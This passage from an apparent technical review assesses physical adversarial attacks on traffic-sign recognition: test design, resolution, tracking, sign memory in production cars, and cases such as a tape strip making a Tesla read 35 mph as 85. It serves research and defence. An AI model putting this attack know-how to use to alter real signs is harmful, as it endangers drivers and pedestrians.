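Here c is an image of the clean sign from one position, A(c) is the matching image of the altered sign, and f gives the model's answer. The right label is y, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Luo and Xu (2019), in *Region-Wise Attack*, use the same formula for attacks that aim for any wrong answer, but replace f(A(c)) = y* with f(A(c)) ≠ y. Jia and colleagues apply the same rule to hiding attacks.

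Suppose that at 40 m a detector finds the clean sign in 50 of 100 frames and the altered sign in 10, all of them among those 50. The formula gives a success rate of 40 out of 50, or 80%, whereas counting every miss as a success would give 90%. At 70 m the detector might find the clean sign in only two frames, so the success rate could only be 0, 50 or 100%. A careful report therefore gives the detection rates for both signs at every distance, as well as the success rate.

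The formula requires matching pairs of images, one of the clean sign and one of the altered sign. A grid provides these pairs, but on a drive the two signs usually appear in separate passes, so the tester has to match frames by distance. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by placing the two signs side by side.

A second control, a random pattern with the same area, colours and coarseness, shows whether the adversarial design mattered or any sticker of that size would have worked. Studies that use light have equivalent controls. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), which describes a 30 cm LED display placed in front of road signs, reports that the display did no harm while the LEDs were off. Zimmer and colleagues checked that their classifier still classified the sign correctly when they lit the sign with the infrared lamp but no pattern.

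### Conditions to control or report

A change in light alone can nearly halve an attack's success rate. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) filmed a 60 cm poster designed to be detected as a stop sign (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). It worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine (about 18,000 lux), 74.7% under cloud (7,000 lux) and 47.8% at night (80 lux). Their poster for a 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96.6% of frames at every light level, so the effect of light depends on the pattern. Zimmer and colleagues' lamp produced clearly visible patterns in ambient light of up to 1,100 lux, about a sixth of what Ma and colleagues measured under cloud. Success rates are therefore hard to apply to a particular road unless the light level is also reported.

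Night tests also need the right materials. Real signs have reflective sheeting that sends headlight beams back towards the car. Ordinary paper doesn't, so a white paper sticker can look dark against the bright sign, and a sign printed entirely on paper looks dull.

Colours change between the computer and the road, even in daylight. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* identifies the stop sign's red, which reflections and the camera's white balance had altered, as a major reason its simulated and physical results differed. Photographing the finished sign next to a colour chart would let other researchers check how close the print came to the design.

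Speed affects the results partly through motion blur, which also depends on exposure time, so a report should give both speed and exposure time. Zimmer and colleagues drove past their signs at 10 and 30 km/h, starting 30 m away. The attack that made a stop sign register as a speed limit sign worked in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h, while the hiding attack's success rate rose from 79.8% to 85.7%. They attribute some of the variation to differences in the driving path and to the several hours the tests took. They did not test higher speeds, for safety reasons. Rain, fog and dirt on the windscreen can also blur an unaltered sign, so each condition needs its own runs with unaltered signs.

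No one can calculate how many pixels the sign filled without the camera's field of view, its image width and the network's input size. Ma and colleagues matched their camera's focal length and resolution to those of the cameras in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Zimmer and colleagues repeated one of their indoor tests with a second camera, and nine of ten patterns still worked.

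The overall success rate depends on which frames are counted. If a car starts 30 m from the sign and drives at a steady speed, almost half the frames come from the last 14 m, where a car at 50 km/h can no longer stop in time. The share is even larger if the driver slows down near the sign. An attack that works only at the end of the approach can therefore succeed in close to 50% of frames without ever working early enough to matter.

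Reporting results by distance solves this problem. Ma and colleagues designed a stop-sign poster on the detector YOLO v5, then tested it on six other detectors and reported the success rate for each 5 m range of distance. The average rate was 64% against YOLO v4, but the rate fell from 100% within 10 m to 17% between 25 and 30 m. The rate against Faster R-CNN was 100% at every distance. The camera and the poster were the same, so low resolution alone can't explain the drop. How well each detector uses a small image also matters.

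*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) goes further, although it studies number plates rather than road signs. The researchers photographed plates with and without an adversarial border and calculated how strongly performance depended on the camera's distance and angle. They used distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. Comparing the results with and without the border helps to distinguish a weakening attack from a camera that is having more trouble reading the plate.

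### A small print at close range

A printed sign looks as large as a real one at

equivalent distance = test distance × width of real sign / width of print

The table assumes that the sign fills the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet. A real stop sign is 76 cm wide, so each metre in the test corresponds to about 3.6 m on the road. The table gives the pixels on the sign for two of the cameras compared earlier, the 50° one and Continental's 110° one.

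| Distance to A4 print | Equivalent distance on the road | Pixels, 50° camera | Pixels, 110° camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.8 m | 576 | 268 |
| 1 m | 3.6 m | 288 | 134 |
| 1.5 m | 5.4 m | 192 | 89 |
| 4 m | 14.5 m | 72 | 33 |
| 16 m | 58 m | 18 | 8 |

At 1.5 m, even the 110° camera would put 89 pixels on the sign, about five times the 18 that Zimmer and colleagues' classifier needed. The camera would have to be between about 4 and 16 m from the print to cover the part of the approach in which a car at 50 km/h has to recognise the sign and brake. Small prints are usable if the tester moves back far enough, but they can't reproduce motion blur, reflective sheeting or the air between a car and a distant sign.

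*The Outline of Deception* (December 2025) tested, only at close range, an attack that changes a narrow ring around the edge of the sign. The researchers photographed A4 prints with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, head-on and from 15° to either side, then cropped the photos for four classifiers. The ring fooled the classifier it was designed for in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43–52%. All four classifiers had read every clean print correctly in the same positions, so the comparison between clean and altered signs is sound.

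The success rate fell with distance. The researchers suggest that poorer sampling of the small prints may be part of the reason, but a shortage of pixels is an unlikely explanation. The classifiers took images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the phone's pictures were 3,072 pixels wide. If the sign filled the sheet, it would have been more than 128 pixels across even from 1.5 m, unless the phone's field of view was wider than about 118°. Focus, camera noise or the cropping may have contributed.

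The test can't show what would happen to a ring this thin at long range. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, or about 3 cm on a stop sign that fills the picture. At 58 m, the 50° camera would record that width as 0.7 of a pixel. The sceptics' argument should apply best to this kind of pattern, but the longest distance tested was about 50 m shorter than that.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026) has the same limitation, because its longest test distance was 4.58 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. The researchers tested a defence that uses written descriptions of signs to guide a classifier's training. The defence raised the number of correct readings of the altered speed limit sign from 6 to 12 out of 16.

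This apparently large improvement is based on 16 cases that are not independent trials, because they come from four classifiers tested on photographs taken at four distances. In the study's much larger tests on image files, the same defence raised accuracy against this type of patch by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The defence is probably less effective than the physical result suggests, and that result has little bearing on low resolution. The researchers also describe no photographs of the clean sign from the same four positions, so the patch may not have caused all ten of the ordinary classifiers' mistakes.

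### Substitutes for a road test

Road tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often simulate part of them. Luo and Xu photographed each of three altered signs 100 times, then produced ten versions of each photograph with different amounts of blur and ten more with different contrast. Tuning the pattern for varied photographs raised the attack's success rate at producing a chosen wrong label under blur from about 64% to 88%. This is a cheap way to compare two versions of an attack, but it applies each distortion separately, whereas a distant sign is small, blurred and noisy at once. Their physical test also changed the camera's distance by only a metre.

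A more realistic method is to add the pattern to photographs of real streets. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, prepared 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs for this purpose. For each sign, their software works out how to tilt and stretch a digital patch to fit the sign's surface. It then adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the light in the photograph:

P′ = αP + β

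P is the digital patch, α sets its contrast, and β sets its brightness. The program estimates α and β by comparing the range of pixel values in the real sign with the range in a standard drawing of the sign.

Hingun and colleagues tested patches on three detectors, with full knowledge of each. They compared results on street photographs with results from a cruder method common in earlier work, which pastes a drawing of a sign onto a random background. The table gives the average success rate over 11 shapes and sizes of sign, counting only signs that the detector recognised without a patch. The small patch was about 25 cm square, and the large one was two rectangles of 25 by 51 cm.

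| Detector | Small patch, pasted drawing | Small patch, street photo | Large patch, pasted drawing | Large patch, street photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% | 100% | 82% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% | 99.9–100% | 86% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% | 96% | 84% |

On octagonal signs, the shape of a stop sign, the small patch succeeded in only 28%, 19% and 2% of the street photographs. Simple simulations can therefore make an attack look far stronger than it is, though very large patches still worked well.

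The main reason was lighting. When Hingun and colleagues left out the brightness adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. A bright digital patch on a dim sign has more contrast than any printed sticker could have in that light. Simplifying the geometry made less difference. These results support doubts about small patches, but the lighting effect has little to do with the sceptics' argument about pixels.

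REAP omits much of what happens to a real sticker. The program adds the patch after the camera has taken the picture, so the patch never passes through a printer, a lens or a sensor. The pictures are also separate photographs, not frames from a car's continuous approach to a sign. To check realism, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch, then compared the positions and colours of the real patches with those of simulated ones. Close agreement on those measures doesn't guarantee that a detector would respond to both in the same way. REAP could still help test the effect of resolution, because its signs range from less than 32 by 32 pixels to more than 96 by 96.

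Zimmer and colleagues simulated a car's approach to the sign while designing their infrared patterns. They shrank the sign to as little as 18 pixels wide and added motion blur, brightness changes of up to 20% and viewing angles of up to 35°. Their stationary outdoor tests covered only 4 to 9 m, so the evidence from longer range comes from driving tests. They averaged the driving results over the whole approach, so it is unclear whether the patterns worked when the sign was 18 pixels wide.

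### How many runs are enough

Hingun and colleagues object that physical tests are usually too small to support statistical conclusions. The problem is easiest to see when an attack never works. If it fails in all of n independent runs, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
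|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three failed runs are therefore compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. Likewise, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

Extra frames from the same pass don't solve this, because they share the same print, light and path. If the sun glared off the sign during a thousand-frame pass, it probably did so in hundreds of the frames. The number of passes matters more, and they should preferably be on different days and use more than one copy of the print.

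Comparing two signs takes even more passes. If a car misses a clean sign in 10% of passes and an altered one in 30%, a tester needs about 62 passes of each sign to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### A test that would answer the objection

The missing experiment would vary the number of pixels on the sign while holding the sign, the pattern and the light constant. The simplest way is to fix several cameras behind one windscreen and film every pass with all of them. One should be a 1.7-megapixel wide-angle camera of the kind suppliers still sell, and another should have a narrow lens and a high-resolution sensor.

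Testing with several cameras separates the effect of pixel count from other effects of distance. A stop sign spans 21 pixels at 50 m in the 50° camera and at 23 m in Continental's camera. If pixel count is the main factor, an attack should work about equally well in both views. If it works much better at 23 m, something else about distance, such as haze or the viewing angle, is weakening it at 50 m.

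The tester should also shrink the sharp camera's footage in software until the sign has as few pixels as in the wide camera. This changes the resolution but keeps the moment, light and motion the same. It can't replace the real low-resolution camera, because shrinking averages out noise and doesn't reproduce a cheaper lens or a different image processor. But if both methods give the same result, the number of pixels is very likely the cause.

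The car should start at least 100 m from the sign, which is enough distance for a gentle stop from 80 km/h. Testers should report results in narrow bands of distance and sign size in pixels, with the clean sign's detection rate for each band.

Four signs would be enough, all on real reflective sheeting:

- a clean sign
- a sign with an attack designed for the whole range of distances
- a sign with the same shapes and colours rearranged at random
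- a sign with a fine pattern designed for a single close view

The last of these checks the test itself. A fine pattern should fade with distance, so if it doesn't appear to, something is wrong with the measurements. Driving past each of the four signs 62 times makes 248 passes, which would take a little over 12 hours at three minutes each. The order should be random so that changes in the light don't favour one sign.

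The detectors that process the footage should include several that the attacker did not use to design the pattern. At least some passes should use production cars, and testers should record what each car displays and whether it brakes. Ma and colleagues' test of two production cars is a useful model. They drove past the poster ten times in each scenario, moving the car away after every pass and checking that no earlier sign was still stored before the next one. An observer in the back watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of passes overall. The test lacked a control, so a new one should add passes with an ordinary poster in the same place.

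The sceptics would be right if the cars and detectors recognised the altered sign as often as the clean one while there was still time to brake, and if lowering the resolution of the sharp footage corrected the wrong readings.

The researchers who design attacks would be right if the altered sign kept causing errors at every size at which the detector could still find the unaltered sign. The errors would have to occur with footage from the low-resolution camera as well as with the shrunken footage, and on detectors the attacker had not studied. If they occurred only on the detector the attacker had studied, the test would show that low resolution doesn't erase the pattern, but not whether the attack threatens cars on sale.

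A large difference between cars that capture the sign with similar numbers of pixels would support the third view, that the whole car matters more than its camera. So would a car that misread the altered sign in most frames but still displayed it correctly on nearly every pass.

The random pattern's results could contradict all three predictions. If the random pattern made detectors miss the sign as often as the designed one did, the detectors would have trouble with partly covered signs in general. Such stickers would still be dangerous, but making them would not require an optimisation program.

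## Whether errors in single frames become errors of the whole car

A car may still display a stop sign or stop for it when its detector misses the sign in half the frames. The camera records many frames during the approach, and other software determines which detections to use, how long to keep them and when the car should act. Supporters of the third view think this software matters more than the camera. If they are right, the frame-level success rates from outdoor tests are a poor guide to what a car will do.

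Lu and colleagues made an early version of this argument with their majority vote, but the driving software that researchers have since examined instead tracks objects from frame to frame, and some production cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it.

### Tracking

A tracker links detections in successive frames into one object and keeps that object when detections briefly stop. It adds a sign to its list only after the detector finds the sign in H consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector misses it in R consecutive frames. Baidu's Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and the open-source system Autoware uses H = 3 and R = 5.

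The table applies Apollo's settings to a camera that takes 20 frames a second, assuming that the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame.

| Share of frames in which the attack hides the sign | Average wait before tracking starts | Average time before tracking stops |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 s | 98 s |
| 60% | 3.2 s | 2.6 s |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 0.4 s |

Tracking increases the difference between weak and strong attacks. If an attack hides the sign in 30% of frames, the sign enters the tracker's list within about half a second and practically never leaves it. At 90%, the sign practically never enters the list. A car at 50 km/h with the 50° camera takes about three seconds to cover the stretch that matters, from 58 m to 14 m before the sign, so an attack that hides the sign in 60% of frames could succeed or fail. Real misses also tend to come in runs, which makes both long gaps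 and long sightings more common than assumed in the table.

### Published attacks in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published hiding attacks would make a car with a tracker run a stop sign. They stood full-size altered signs beside a road, filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of the approach. They then drove a car towards a stop sign in simulation and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the rates they had measured. The car's software included a standard tracker, Apollo's route planner and the speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

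The test covered five attack-detector pairings, using attacks by Eykholt, Zhao and Jia and their colleagues. The simulated car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although four of the five pairings had hidden the sign from the detector in 41% to 71% of frames on average.

Those averages overstate the effect of the attacks, because they include distances at which the detector could not find a clean sign either. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found the sign.

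| Detector and sign | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, clean | 100% | 71.3% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLO v2, Eykholt and colleagues' attack | 90.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, clean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
| YOLO v3, Zhao and colleagues' attack | 100% | 100% | 90.4% | 38.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, clean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 89.4% |
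| YOLO v5, Jia and colleagues' attack | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 88.2% | 48.4% |

Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLO v2, the pairing that averaged 71%, had hardly any effect beyond 10 m. From 10 to 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one, and beyond 20 m it almost never found either.

The attacks on YOLO v3 and YOLO v5 worked at long range but failed while the car still had room to brake. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake. Between 20 and 15 m, YOLO v3 detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

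Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's motion. Earlier designers had drawn the simulated sizes of the sign evenly from a range, but a car doesn't see all sizes equally often. A sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed spends twice as long watching the sign grow from 20 to 40 pixels as from 40 to 80. The redesigned attacks therefore sampled each size with probability

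p(sᵢ) = (1 / sᵢ²) / Σₖ (1 / sₖ²)

They also ignored distances too short for the car to stop, and distances at which the detector could barely find a clean sign.

The simulated car now ran the stop sign in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector and speed. The rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, and each change alone raised it much less. The attack on YOLO v5 worked in every run at 35 mph but in only one of ten runs at 25 mph, and that one success required an extra penalty on roughness. A slower car can brake later, so the attack has to keep working closer to the sign.

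This result weakens the claim that a tracker alone protects a car. It also counts against the sceptics, because the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 worked best when the sign was small in the image. The attack hid the sign in 93% of frames at 20 to 25 m and in almost all frames beyond that, but in none at 5 to 10 m. By the time the detector could find the sign reliably, a car at 35 mph was too close to stop.

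The attackers again had full knowledge of the detector, and the tests involved no real car. Tracking did not stop every published attack. Patterned shirts from earlier research, designed to hide pedestrians, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs before any redesign.

### Printed speed limits on a test track

Researchers at the car-electronics company Harman fooled a production car in 2019 and described the attack in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They knew nothing about the car's recognition software, so they made many altered signs and selected the most promising ones.

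They first produced about 1,500 altered speed limit signs using classifiers they had trained themselves. The alterations were shades of grey that could pass for wear or sun damage. They showed the signs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 m at angles of up to 45°, and ran the photographs through a classifier of a different design. It misclassified about 100 of the signs in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the clean version correctly. The researchers picked the final set from these by hand and printed it at full size.

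The researchers put the printed signs and clean ones around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, in different light and lane positions. They recorded the recognition system's output from the car's internal data network instead of watching the dashboard.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. Because they worked so consistently, the outcome was probably determined by the pattern rather than by a chance error in a single frame. This is some of the best evidence that a fairly subtle pattern can survive a production car's camera, and whatever software processes its images, at ordinary road speeds.

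The 40% applies to signs that had already survived two rounds of selection, so it is not the chance that an attacker's first sign would work. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% to transfer. They also defined success in an unusual way. They counted it as a failure when the car showed nothing, although that is the aim of a hiding attack, and as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute, which some signs caused.

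### Thirty combinations on four cars

One car can't represent all the others. Wang, Xie and colleagues, a team also led by Ningfei Wang, borrowed or rented four cars, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

Car 1 recognised stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, and car 2 recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The team tried three hiding attacks, by Eykholt, Zhao and Jia and their respective colleagues, all of which had transferred between detectors in earlier outdoor tests. They computed each attack on two source models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 30 combinations of function, attack and source model.

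None of the three original teams had published its code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, against the detectors the original teams had targeted.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 m from the sign, too far away to detect even a clean one, and drove towards it at 5 mph (8 km/h), the speed limit on the roof. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The team ran every combination three times. All the cars displayed the clean signs in every run.

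The table gives the number of successful attacks out of the number of runs.

| Attack | Source model | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2–4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/9 |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/9 |
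| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/9 |
| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/9 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both on car 2's stop-sign function, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original teams transferred their attacks to other detectors. With three runs each, any one of the 28 could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, but it is unlikely that many of them have rates that high.

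Success against research detectors did not predict success against cars. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs here. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but was one of the two that worked. Manufacturers and attackers therefore can't rely on published transfer rates to judge whether an attack will work on a car.

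### Cars that remember signs

When Wang, Xie and colleagues investigated the low success rate, they found that most of the cars had spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position.

To test this, the team parked the car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the sign's location. If the car had stored a speed limit, the limit appeared on the display at that point. If it had stored a stop sign, the icon stayed on until the car passed the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every run, including those with a 60-second wait, but Car 1 didn't retain it even for 20 seconds. Ordinary tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds, so it can't explain how the other three cars retained the sign.

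Memory makes hiding attacks harder, because one clear sighting during the approach can be enough for the car to display the sign. It makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason. Wang, Xie and colleagues put this into two formulas:

system-level hiding = Πᵢ hᵢ^(d / (n · v · t))

system-level appearing = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − aᵢ)^(d / (n · v · t))

Here d is the distance over which the car can detect a clean sign, divided into n equal segments. The frame-level success rate in segment i is hᵢ for a hiding attack and aᵢ for an appearing attack. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time the car must see a sign to memorise it. The car covers v · t in that time, so the approach contains d / (v · t) chances to memorise the sign. The exponent is the number of those chances in each segment.

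Suppose a hiding attack and an appearing attack both have a frame-level success rate of 50%, and each gets one independent chance in each of five segments. The hiding attack has to succeed in all five, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The appearing attack needs at least one success, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

These figures treat the segments as independent, but a sign hidden at 25 m may well be more likely to be hidden at 20 m. If each attack either succeeded in all five segments or failed in all five, both attacks would work on 50% of approaches. The true figure for hiding probably lies between 3% and 50%, and frame-level averages can't show where.

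Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that when an attack changes a sign's label, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work in the last stretch before the car passes the sign. Otherwise, the attack has to work at the farthest distance at which the car stores a sign, where low resolution should matter most.

### Where on the approach the attacks fail

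Wang, Xie and colleagues also applied the formula to outdoor measurements of the three attacks on detectors that the attackers fully knew. The table gives the resulting system-level rate and the share of frames in which the detector missed the altered stop sign, both on average and at each distance.

| Attack and detector | System level | Average | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
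|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 | 6.6% | 56.8% | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 45.1% | 87.1% | 84.6% | 56.6% | 82.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 5.2% | 47.5% | 88.9% | 57.1% | 13.6% | 3.1% | 47.8% | 74.5% |

The first row gives Robust Physical Perturbations, the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' attack, a 100% success rate at 25 to 30 m, but this reflects the detector's short range rather than the attack. The row's figures match those for YOLO v2 in the 2023 simulation study to the decimal, and in that study YOLO v2 also missed the clean sign in every frame beyond 20 m. The row is therefore no evidence that the pattern survives at a distance, and it doesn't contradict the sceptics. It does show that the detector would find the altered sign before the car passed it, because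 the attack fails at 5 to 10 m, where the camera has plenty of pixels.

The row for Jia and colleagues' attack is better evidence against a simple resolution argument. In the 2023 recordings, YOLO v5 found a clean sign in about 89% of frames at 25 to 30 m, so the attack probably caused most of the misses there. Yet the attack almost completely failed at 15 to 20 m, where a stop sign spans about 52 to 70 pixels in the 50° camera, compared with 35 to 42 at the longer range. A shortage of pixels therefore can't explain the failure at the shorter range.

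The system-level rate of 6.6% is an average over three speeds and many possible values of t, from 0.05 seconds to one second, because nobody outside the manufacturers knows how short a sighting is enough. For a car at 30 mph, a direct calculation from the figures in the first row gives about 15% if the car needs one second to memorise a sign, and about 2% if it needs half a second.

The formula also counts an attack as a failure if the car notices the sign just before passing it. At 50 km/h, an icon that appears 7 m before a stop sign gives the driver half a second. The 2023 simulation measured whether the car can still stop. By that measure, Zhao and colleagues' attack looks far more dangerous than it does by the formula, which gives 45.1%. The attack hid the sign in at least 99% of frames between 30 m and 15 m away, and 15 m is about the braking distance at 30 mph. Applying the formula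 to that stretch alone gives at least 94% at that speed.

That high rate may be hard to reproduce. In 2023, a version of the same attack, printed from images that Zhao and colleagues supplied, hid the sign from YOLO v3 in only about 10% of frames at 15 to 20 m. The team rebuilt the attack themselves for the later test. Small differences in how researchers make or film a sign can apparently matter more than the formula behind the attack.

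When the team ran the three attacks on six other detectors, the average frame-level rate was 39.1% and the system-level rate was 12.6%. The system-level rate is closer to the 6.7% they had measured on real cars, and they concluded that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed.

### Whether memory explains the failures

The results for individual cars don't fit that explanation very well. Car 1 had no memory, so it should have been the easiest to fool, but it displayed the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs. The only car that any attack fooled, Car 2, did have memory.

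The comparison isn't quite fair to the explanation, because any display of the stop sign before the car passed it may have counted as a failure for the attack. By that standard, a car without memory also needs to detect the sign only briefly. But car 2 is still hard to explain. At 5 mph, the approach from 50 m takes about 22 seconds. If one second is enough to memorise a sign and errors are independent from one second to the next, an attack must succeed in about 97% of those seconds to have a 50% chance of hiding the sign throughout. Two attacks hid it throughout three times out of three. Either they hid the sign from car 2's detector almost continuously, or the detector's errors were strongly linked from one moment to the next.

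The simplest explanation is that the detectors differed. Car 2's stop-sign detector was probably the only one that shared weaknesses with the models used to compute the two successful patterns. Memory may have kept some speed limit readings correct, but the test can't show this because all three cars that read speed limits had memory.

Driving slowly probably made the signs harder to hide. By the formula, an attack that works in 90% of one-second sightings would hide a sign throughout a 50 m approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph, but about 67% of the time at 30 mph, because the faster car covers the distance in under four seconds. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work at road speed. Motion blur and a different set of frames could also change the result in either direction.

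The test also doesn't show whether low camera resolution protected any of the cars, because they differed in their cameras, detectors and display rules, and the team published no camera specifications. Stored maps almost certainly didn't protect them, since no map would include a temporary sign on a parking roof. The team also found no evidence that sign recognition used anything except the camera in 12 of the 13 brands that had it, including all those tested.

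### False signs and real braking

The formulas predict that appearing attacks do much better than hiding attacks on cars with memory. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack had about three times the frame-level success rate of their appearing attack against the detector both were designed for. But at the system level, Wang, Xie and colleagues calculated success rates of 87.6% for the appearing attack and 45.1% for the hiding attack. On other detectors, the system-level rates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

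Ma and colleagues' posters succeeded 97% of the time on two production cars, which is consistent with this, although those posters were also a newer design. Memory also makes some refinements to appearing attacks almost pointless. Nesting one pattern inside another, as Zhao and colleagues did to extend the range, raised the average frame-level rate by 22 percentage points in one test, but raised the calculated system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

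Making a car display a false icon is easier than making it brake. Ma and colleagues tested several false stop signs on a simulated self-driving car, running each ten times. Their poster made the car stop every time, while patterns from earlier research never did. The detector recognised the earlier patterns only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. In a separate outdoor comparison using YOLO v3, Zhao and colleagues' pattern worked only to about 15 m, while Ma and colleagues' poster worked to 30 m. One late detection may be enough to light an icon, but a false sign has to be recognisable from a distance to make the car stop, so low resolution could still protect a car against false stops.

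Recent simulations also show detection errors that don't change a car's driving. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (*Dynamic Deception*, 2026) put a red camellia containing a hidden stop-sign pattern on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. They tested it on Simlingo, a driving program that describes the scene in words before choosing an action. With one pedestrian standing at a junction, the program reported a stop sign about 18 times per run, up from 10 with a plain shirt, but the car never stopped for the false sign in ten runs.

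The car stopped in five of ten runs when two pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern, walked along with it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues attribute this to the pattern staying in view longer. The car also stopped in three of ten runs when the shirts showed a camellia with no hidden pattern, and in one of ten when they were plain. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that false detections can be harmless than that moving pedestrians make them dangerous.

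The attack's success also depended on the pattern's size. It worked when the researchers enlarged a single pedestrian until the pattern on the shirt was as big as a real stop sign. At the shirt's normal size, the pattern changed what the program reported but not how it drove.

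## Tape and written text as alterations that need no fine detail

A strip of black tape about 5 cm long once made a Tesla read a 35 mph speed limit sign as 85 mph. The strip has hardly any fine detail, so the sceptics' objection that a camera loses such detail at a distance barely applies to it. Printed words have more detail, but an attacker can make the letters large enough for the camera to read. If such simple alterations can change what a car does, low resolution protects it only against alterations that depend on fine detail.

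### From four stickers to one strip of tape

Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, researchers at the computer security company McAfee, started with much more elaborate alterations. According to *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), they first reproduced sticker attacks from earlier papers and tested them on their own classifier, using a high-resolution webcam. One set of stickers made the classifier label a stop sign "Added Lane". The researchers then switched to speed limit signs, because cars at the time did not brake for stop signs by themselves, and got the classifier to read a 35 mph sign as 45. The classifier still gave the right answer when they covered part of a sign or placed stickers at random.

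The researchers next tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. The attack worked almost immediately, and the Model X read the sign as 85 mph. They then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working. The car still displayed 85 after they had gone from four stickers to one strip of electrical tape, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

By then the optimisation apparently no longer mattered. In McAfee's examples, the car misread the sign differently from the webcam classifier, and a much smaller alteration was enough to fool it. The most likely explanation is that the tape made the 3 look more like an 8.

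The tape didn't work every time. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the researchers ran 125 tests on the Model X over four days, with stickers in various arrangements. In 43 of the tests they used the single strip on the 3, and the car read 85 in 25 of those, or 58%. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 72%. A spokesperson told The Register that the misreading was not fully reliable while the car was moving. The published figures don't include how often the car misread a clean sign, or one with the same strip elsewhere, so they can't show how much the tape's position mattered.

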